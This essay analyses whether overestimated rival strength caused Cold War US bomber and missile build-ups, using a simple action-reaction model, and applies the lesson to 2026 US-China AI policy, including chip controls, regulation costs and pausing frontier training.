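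At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to something much more limited, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the two arrangements in almost the same words. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or exchanges of data about models or chips.

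Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would warrant using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Reporting such an incident would reveal something about a model the other side had never seen, so both governments have a reason to report late or vaguely.

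## Whether mistaken estimates cause build-ups

In 1967 President Johnson told an audience that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about Soviet missiles to be far off. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said. He was praising the space programme, so he had a reason to stress its savings, but many critics of the arms race have made the same claim. The dates of the decisions show that American leaders ordered some weapons while they believed the high estimates, but planned many more after they had stopped believing them.

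### Extra money for B-52s

In 1955 the Air Force announced that it would speed up its B-52 schedule by 35 percent. According to Time, this would give it 500 of the bombers by 1958 instead of 1959. So that year's alarm about Soviet bombers brought a planned force forward without making it larger, though earlier worries about them may have influenced the original plan too.

Pressure to build more bombers grew in 1956. Boeing was building about six B-52s a month, and shortly before the Symington hearings Defense Secretary Wilson called for raising the eventual goal from 17 a month to 20. In June General LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion. Senate Democrats wanted to add $1.16 billion for the Air Force to a defense budget of $34.9 billion, and Republicans offered $500 million, mostly for B-52s. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956) that Wilson called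 the Democrats' effort "phony" and said he would have asked for the money if he had thought it necessary.

Wilson lost on 26 June, when senators rejected a cut in funds for aircraft and Air Force operations by 47 votes to 42, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 172* (1956). *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956), an editorial in The Press, put the Senate's increase at nearly $1 billion. It attributed the vote to a fierce public contest between the Army, Navy and Air Force, in which the Air Force's main argument was LeMay's forecast of Soviet superiority by 1960.

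The false forecast clearly helped to win funding in the Senate, but it is harder to show that it led to many bombers being built. In 1957, Wilson said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production, and he cut the planned B-52 rate from 20 a month to 15, Time reported. The new rate was below the goal of 17 set before the hearings. He also wanted to wait for an improved B-52 and the new B-58 bomber, so the better intelligence was not his only reason.

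By mid-1961 the Air Force had 555 B-52s, and the Pentagon planned to stop at 630, which was 130 more than the 1955 plan called for. The bomber gap may explain some of those 130 aircraft, but it cannot explain most of the fleet.

### Eisenhower after Sputnik

After Sputnik, Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion in fiscal 1958 to speed up work on missiles and missile detection and to spread bombers over more bases, as TIME reported. The request was less than 2 percent of the federal budget. Some of the spending made sense even if the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs, because a small number of missiles could destroy bombers crowded onto a few airfields.

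Air Force leaders asked for almost $2 billion on top of their planned budget for fiscal 1959, and Eisenhower asked why they were still buying B-52s. In *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes that Eisenhower took heavy criticism for playing down the bomber gap, Sputnik and the missile gap. Eisenhower thought the threats were inflated and worried more about the deficit.

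In January 1960 Eisenhower submitted a record $41 billion defence budget and said he would go no higher. That summer he agreed to spend more. TIME attributed the change to the loss of the U-2, the failed summit with Khrushchev, Soviet hostility and election-year pressure. It did not cite a new count of Soviet missiles, and the official forecast had fallen in February. But all the candidates were calling for more defence spending, partly because many people believed in the missile gap. The false estimates therefore probably affected the budget through election-year politics, even though they did not persuade Eisenhower himself.

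Policy could also influence the choice of estimate. When the agencies offered a range, a politician who already wanted more missiles could pick the figure that justified them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes a judgment that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers".

### Kennedy, McNamara and the thousand Minutemen

Kennedy's first defence plan is the best example of a mistaken estimate leading to more weapons. Kahan and Long (1972) write in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that his officials took office genuinely believing that the United States might soon be at a disadvantage. Kennedy tripled the rate of building submarines for Polaris, a missile launched from underwater, and doubled production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could fire quickly from underground silos. In early 1961 the intelligence agencies still expected a large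 Soviet force, so these additions were a reasonable response to the official forecast. They went ahead even though McNamara had remarked in February that there was no gap.

The larger decision came in September. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* reached the White House shortly after the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In it, McNamara put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50, called the Soviet build-up deliberately paced and saw no crash programme. He still recommended 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967. The table compares his plan with what the services wanted and with the forces he described in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967).

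| Weapon | McNamara's 1961 plan for mid-1967 | The services' proposal | Actual force in September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 900 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Mobile Minuteman | 100 | 300 | none listed |
| Polaris missiles | 656 | 720 | 656 |
| B-52 bombers | 630 | 675 | about 600 long-range bombers |

McNamara already knew the missile gap was false when he proposed a missile force, and the United States built almost exactly the force he proposed. A belief that the Soviets were ahead at the time therefore cannot explain the build-up.

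A milder version of the claim still holds, because McNamara continued to take the discredited estimate into account. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964. The American plan was for about 850, two to four times as many, and he assured Kennedy that this would equal the Soviet force even if the most pessimistic estimate, from the Air Force, proved right. He also wrote that the United States did not intend to let itself be seriously outnumbered.

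He did resist the services' larger proposals, which would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. He calculated that in 1967, under middling assumptions, either his force or theirs could absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy 79 percent of Soviet urban industry. The larger force would destroy 25 percent of Soviet missile silos instead of 7 percent, but he thought the gain was not worth the cost.

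In December 1962, more than a year after the missile gap had disappeared, McNamara's advice to Kennedy on handling the remaining uncertainty was to "take that requirement and double it and buy it", according to the transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). A planner who doubles whatever the analysts recommend will overbuild even when they are right. Better intelligence would still have led to a smaller force by lowering the requirement, but it would not have removed the margin added by doubling.

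Historians have also looked beyond intelligence to explain the build-up. In an interview for WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara described an orderly process in which officials turned foreign policy into strategy, strategy into forces and forces into budgets. In *Politics and Force Levels*, the strategic scholar Desmond Ball argued instead that bargaining largely determined the number of missiles. Some White House advisers would have accepted far fewer, the Air Force wanted far more, and McNamara needed a figure he could defend in Congress.

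Christopher Preble, a historian who wrote a book on Kennedy and the missile gap, links Kennedy's charge of a missile gap to a wider complaint that Eisenhower's thrift hurt both defence and the economy. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013), in a Cato Institute paper, attribute the American mix of bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles to competition among the services. On these accounts, the missile gap made a build-up easier to sell, but supporters of the build-up had other reasons to want it. A critic in The New York Review of Books called McNamara's conduct a "surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap" that wasted billions of dollars.

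The critic's charge of waste is easier to support for 1962 than for 1967. McNamara's 1961 plan allowed for 400 to 1,100 Soviet missiles in protected sites by 1967, although he had no evidence that the Soviet Union was building such sites. A few years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* forecast 600 to 700 operational Soviet launchers in fiscal 1968, more than the agencies had predicted in 1965. The Soviet Union did eventually build many of the missiles he had planned against, perhaps partly because of the American build-up.

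### The Soviet reaction and Cuba

McNamara's plan called for the United States to have 126 ICBMs and 96 Polaris missiles in mid-1962, while the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers. Nearly all the American missiles came from programmes that Eisenhower had begun, because submarines and launch sites took years to build. Kennedy's additions mainly affected the force that Soviet leaders could expect in later years. The planned American total rose to 507 missiles in mid-1963 and 1,137 in mid-1964.

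Kahan and Long argue that the exposure of the missile gap alarmed Moscow as much as the missile numbers did. Soviet leaders now knew that the United States could use photographs to locate their few unprotected missiles as well as count them. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered Gilpatric's speech by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise attack.

This fear was exaggerated, but it had some basis. A document published by The American Prospect (1994) describes a meeting on 20 July 1961 at which military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for such an attack. Some of them apparently believed that American missile superiority might be great enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. Presenting the plans did not mean adopting them, and in September McNamara advised against even trying to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union. He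 thought success was almost certainly impossible and the attempt was likely to provoke an arms race.

In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Kahan and Long think his main motive was to improve the nuclear balance quickly and cheaply. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. By their account, the deployment doubled the number of warheads that Soviet missiles could deliver against the United States.

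They also list other motives. Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, and the United States had backed a failed landing there in 1961. American missiles in Turkey, Italy and Britain already threatened the Soviet Union. Kennedy suspected that success in Cuba would encourage a new Soviet move against Berlin. Some analysts think Khrushchev wanted to repair his standing in the Kremlin after his missile bluff failed. Analysts who stress the defence of Cuba can point to his offer to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade, though those who stress the nuclear balance can reply that conventional forces might have defended the island with much less risk.

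Even if the nuclear balance was Khrushchev's main reason for sending missiles to Cuba, the missile gap was only an indirect cause. He would have faced a large American lead in 1962 even without Kennedy's additions to the US arsenal, though the lead projected for 1964 would have been less frightening. Part of the shock also came from a correct estimate, because Khrushchev needed real missiles once Washington stopped believing in the ones he had falsely claimed to have.

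The later Soviet build-up is an equally uncertain case, because it followed the American one but continued for years after the United States stopped adding launchers.

### A model of action and reaction

McNamara gave the best-known statement of the general theory in his San Francisco speech of September 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either side necessarily triggers a reaction from the other, and that even actions a rival might realistically take can trigger one. If he was right, a mistaken belief about what a rival will do can start an arms race.

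A small model shows how. Suppose two countries each want 10 missiles whatever happens, plus half a missile for every one they believe the other has. Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of their forces. If both count correctly,

*x* = 10 + ½*y* and *y* = 10 + ½*x*,

and both forces settle at 20. At that level each country wants 10 plus half of 20, which is what it already has.

Now suppose the first country multiplies its estimate of the other's force by *m*, while the second still counts correctly. The first equation becomes *x* = 10 + ½*my*. Substituting the second equation into it gives

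*x* = (10 + 5*m*) / (1 − *m*/4).

If the first country doubles its estimate, it settles at 40 missiles and the second at 30. The second country has made no mistake, but it ends up with 50% more missiles because it is reacting to missiles the first country really has. If the first country triples its estimate, the two countries settle at 100 and 60 missiles.

If the first country estimates the other's missiles at four times the true number, the denominator is zero and no settled level exists. Suppose each country starts with 20 missiles. The first believes it faces 80 and builds up to 50, and the other responds by building up to 35. The first then believes it faces 140 and wants 80, and the other wants 50. Each further round adds 30 missiles to the first country's total and 15 to the other's.

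The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. If the first country always adds 20 missiles to the true number, instead of multiplying it, the forces settle at about 33 and 27 missiles. A fixed error has a limited effect in this model because it doesn't grow with the rival's force, as a proportional error does.

The American forecast of February 1960 for the number of Soviet ICBMs the following year was 35 to 50 times too high. In the model, a lasting 35-fold overestimate would produce a runaway race unless each side built fewer than about 0.17 missiles for each one it thought the other had. No runaway race followed, partly because the error did not last and partly because Soviet leaders reacted much less than the model assumes. They kept their ICBM force tiny during the years of greatest American alarm. If the second country in the model always holds its force at 10, a fourfold overestimate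 raises the first country's force from 15 to 30, and the build-up stops there.

The model also predicts that a country will cut its forces when it discovers its mistake. Correct counting would bring the two sides from 40 and 30 missiles back to 20 each. But McNamara kept building after he learned that the missile gap was false. Kahan and Long say he later explained this as a "hedge" against Soviet factories producing many missiles in the near future. The model leaves out hedging, the Air Force and elections. It also assumes a country can add or remove missiles at will, whereas McNamara expected a new Minuteman in its silo to take about 26 months from order to completion.

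That delay gave him an alternative to building missiles in advance as a hedge. He was confident that reconnaissance would reveal a larger Soviet build-up in time, so he expanded the factories so that they could make more than 60 Minutemen a month if necessary. Spare production capacity costs less than a missile force and is less threatening, but it helps only if warning comes more than 26 months ahead.

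Critics have attacked the theory itself. Wohlstetter called it a "portentous tautology", meaning that it sounded profound but amounted to little more than the claim that rivals respond to each other. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, observed that the Soviets built up whether the United States was building up or slowing down. At a 2021 symposium of the National Institute for Public Policy, Payne and other speakers compared the theory with the historical record (Payne 2021, *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*). Brown's remark fits the years after 1967 well. In the model, it would mean that the Soviet Union's basic requirement was far above 10 and that it reacted only weakly to American forces. A false American estimate would then waste American money without changing Soviet forces much.

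### AI decisions and the size of the gap

Most estimates put China about three to nine months behind the US in AI in 2026. If officials or companies would have made the same decision whether they believed the gap was three months or nine, a mistaken estimate did not cause it, even if they cited China as the reason.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and better enforcement of chip controls. The administration would probably have kept every measure in the plan even if China had been nine months behind instead of three. It favoured deregulation anyway, and the plan's instruction to buy only AI models free of ideological bias had little to do with China's progress.

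The argument for chip controls is also compatible with almost any Chinese lag. Anthropic recommended them both when China seemed to be catching up and when the company stressed the American advantage. After DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid wasting it.

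ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares this confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. That goes too far if the complaint is only that the recommendation never changes. Chip controls are meant to slow China's progress, and they could do that whether China is three months behind or nine. To judge the controls, one needs to know how fast China would have moved with more chips, and the lag alone does not show that. A nine-month lag could mean that the controls work or that China would have been behind anyway.

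Opponents of AI regulation often say that it would let China win. Whether it would depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that safety testing for a new model might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train the model. People at AI companies suggested that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent.

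If a 1 percent increase in cost added 1 percent to development time, a developer that needed a year to produce a model would lose less than four days. That is about 4 percent of a three-month lead and just over 1 percent of a nine-month lead, so neither estimate gives much reason to reject the rule. But a rule that delayed each release by two months would use up two thirds of a three-month lead in released models, and less than a quarter of a nine-month lead.

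Supporters of regulation have reasons that do not depend on China. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stresses that AI moves much faster than political institutions. That would be true even if there were no Chinese developers, and American companies would still have each other to race against.

The size of the lag matters most for decisions to slow down. Anthropic has proposed a pause that, according to an analysis from Fudan University, would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification. If they all stopped, the lag would stay the same. But if the side that was behind secretly kept working at its old pace for four months before being detected, a three-month American lead would be gone, while a nine-month lead would shrink to five months. Verification therefore has to be better when the size of the lead is less certain.

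The 2026 essay *America First* suggests that American companies could slow down together without waiting for China, because foreign open-weight developers would probably slow down too. The essay describes this as speculation. If it is right, exactly how far China lags matters less in deciding whether to slow down.

In late November 2026, Amodei announced a smaller step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. If Anthropic set the pace for the whole American frontier and Chinese developers did not slow down, six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead but only about a sixth of a nine-month one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If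 they are right, the delay was acceptable with either lead, but a six-month error in estimating the lead could change the decision on a much longer pause.
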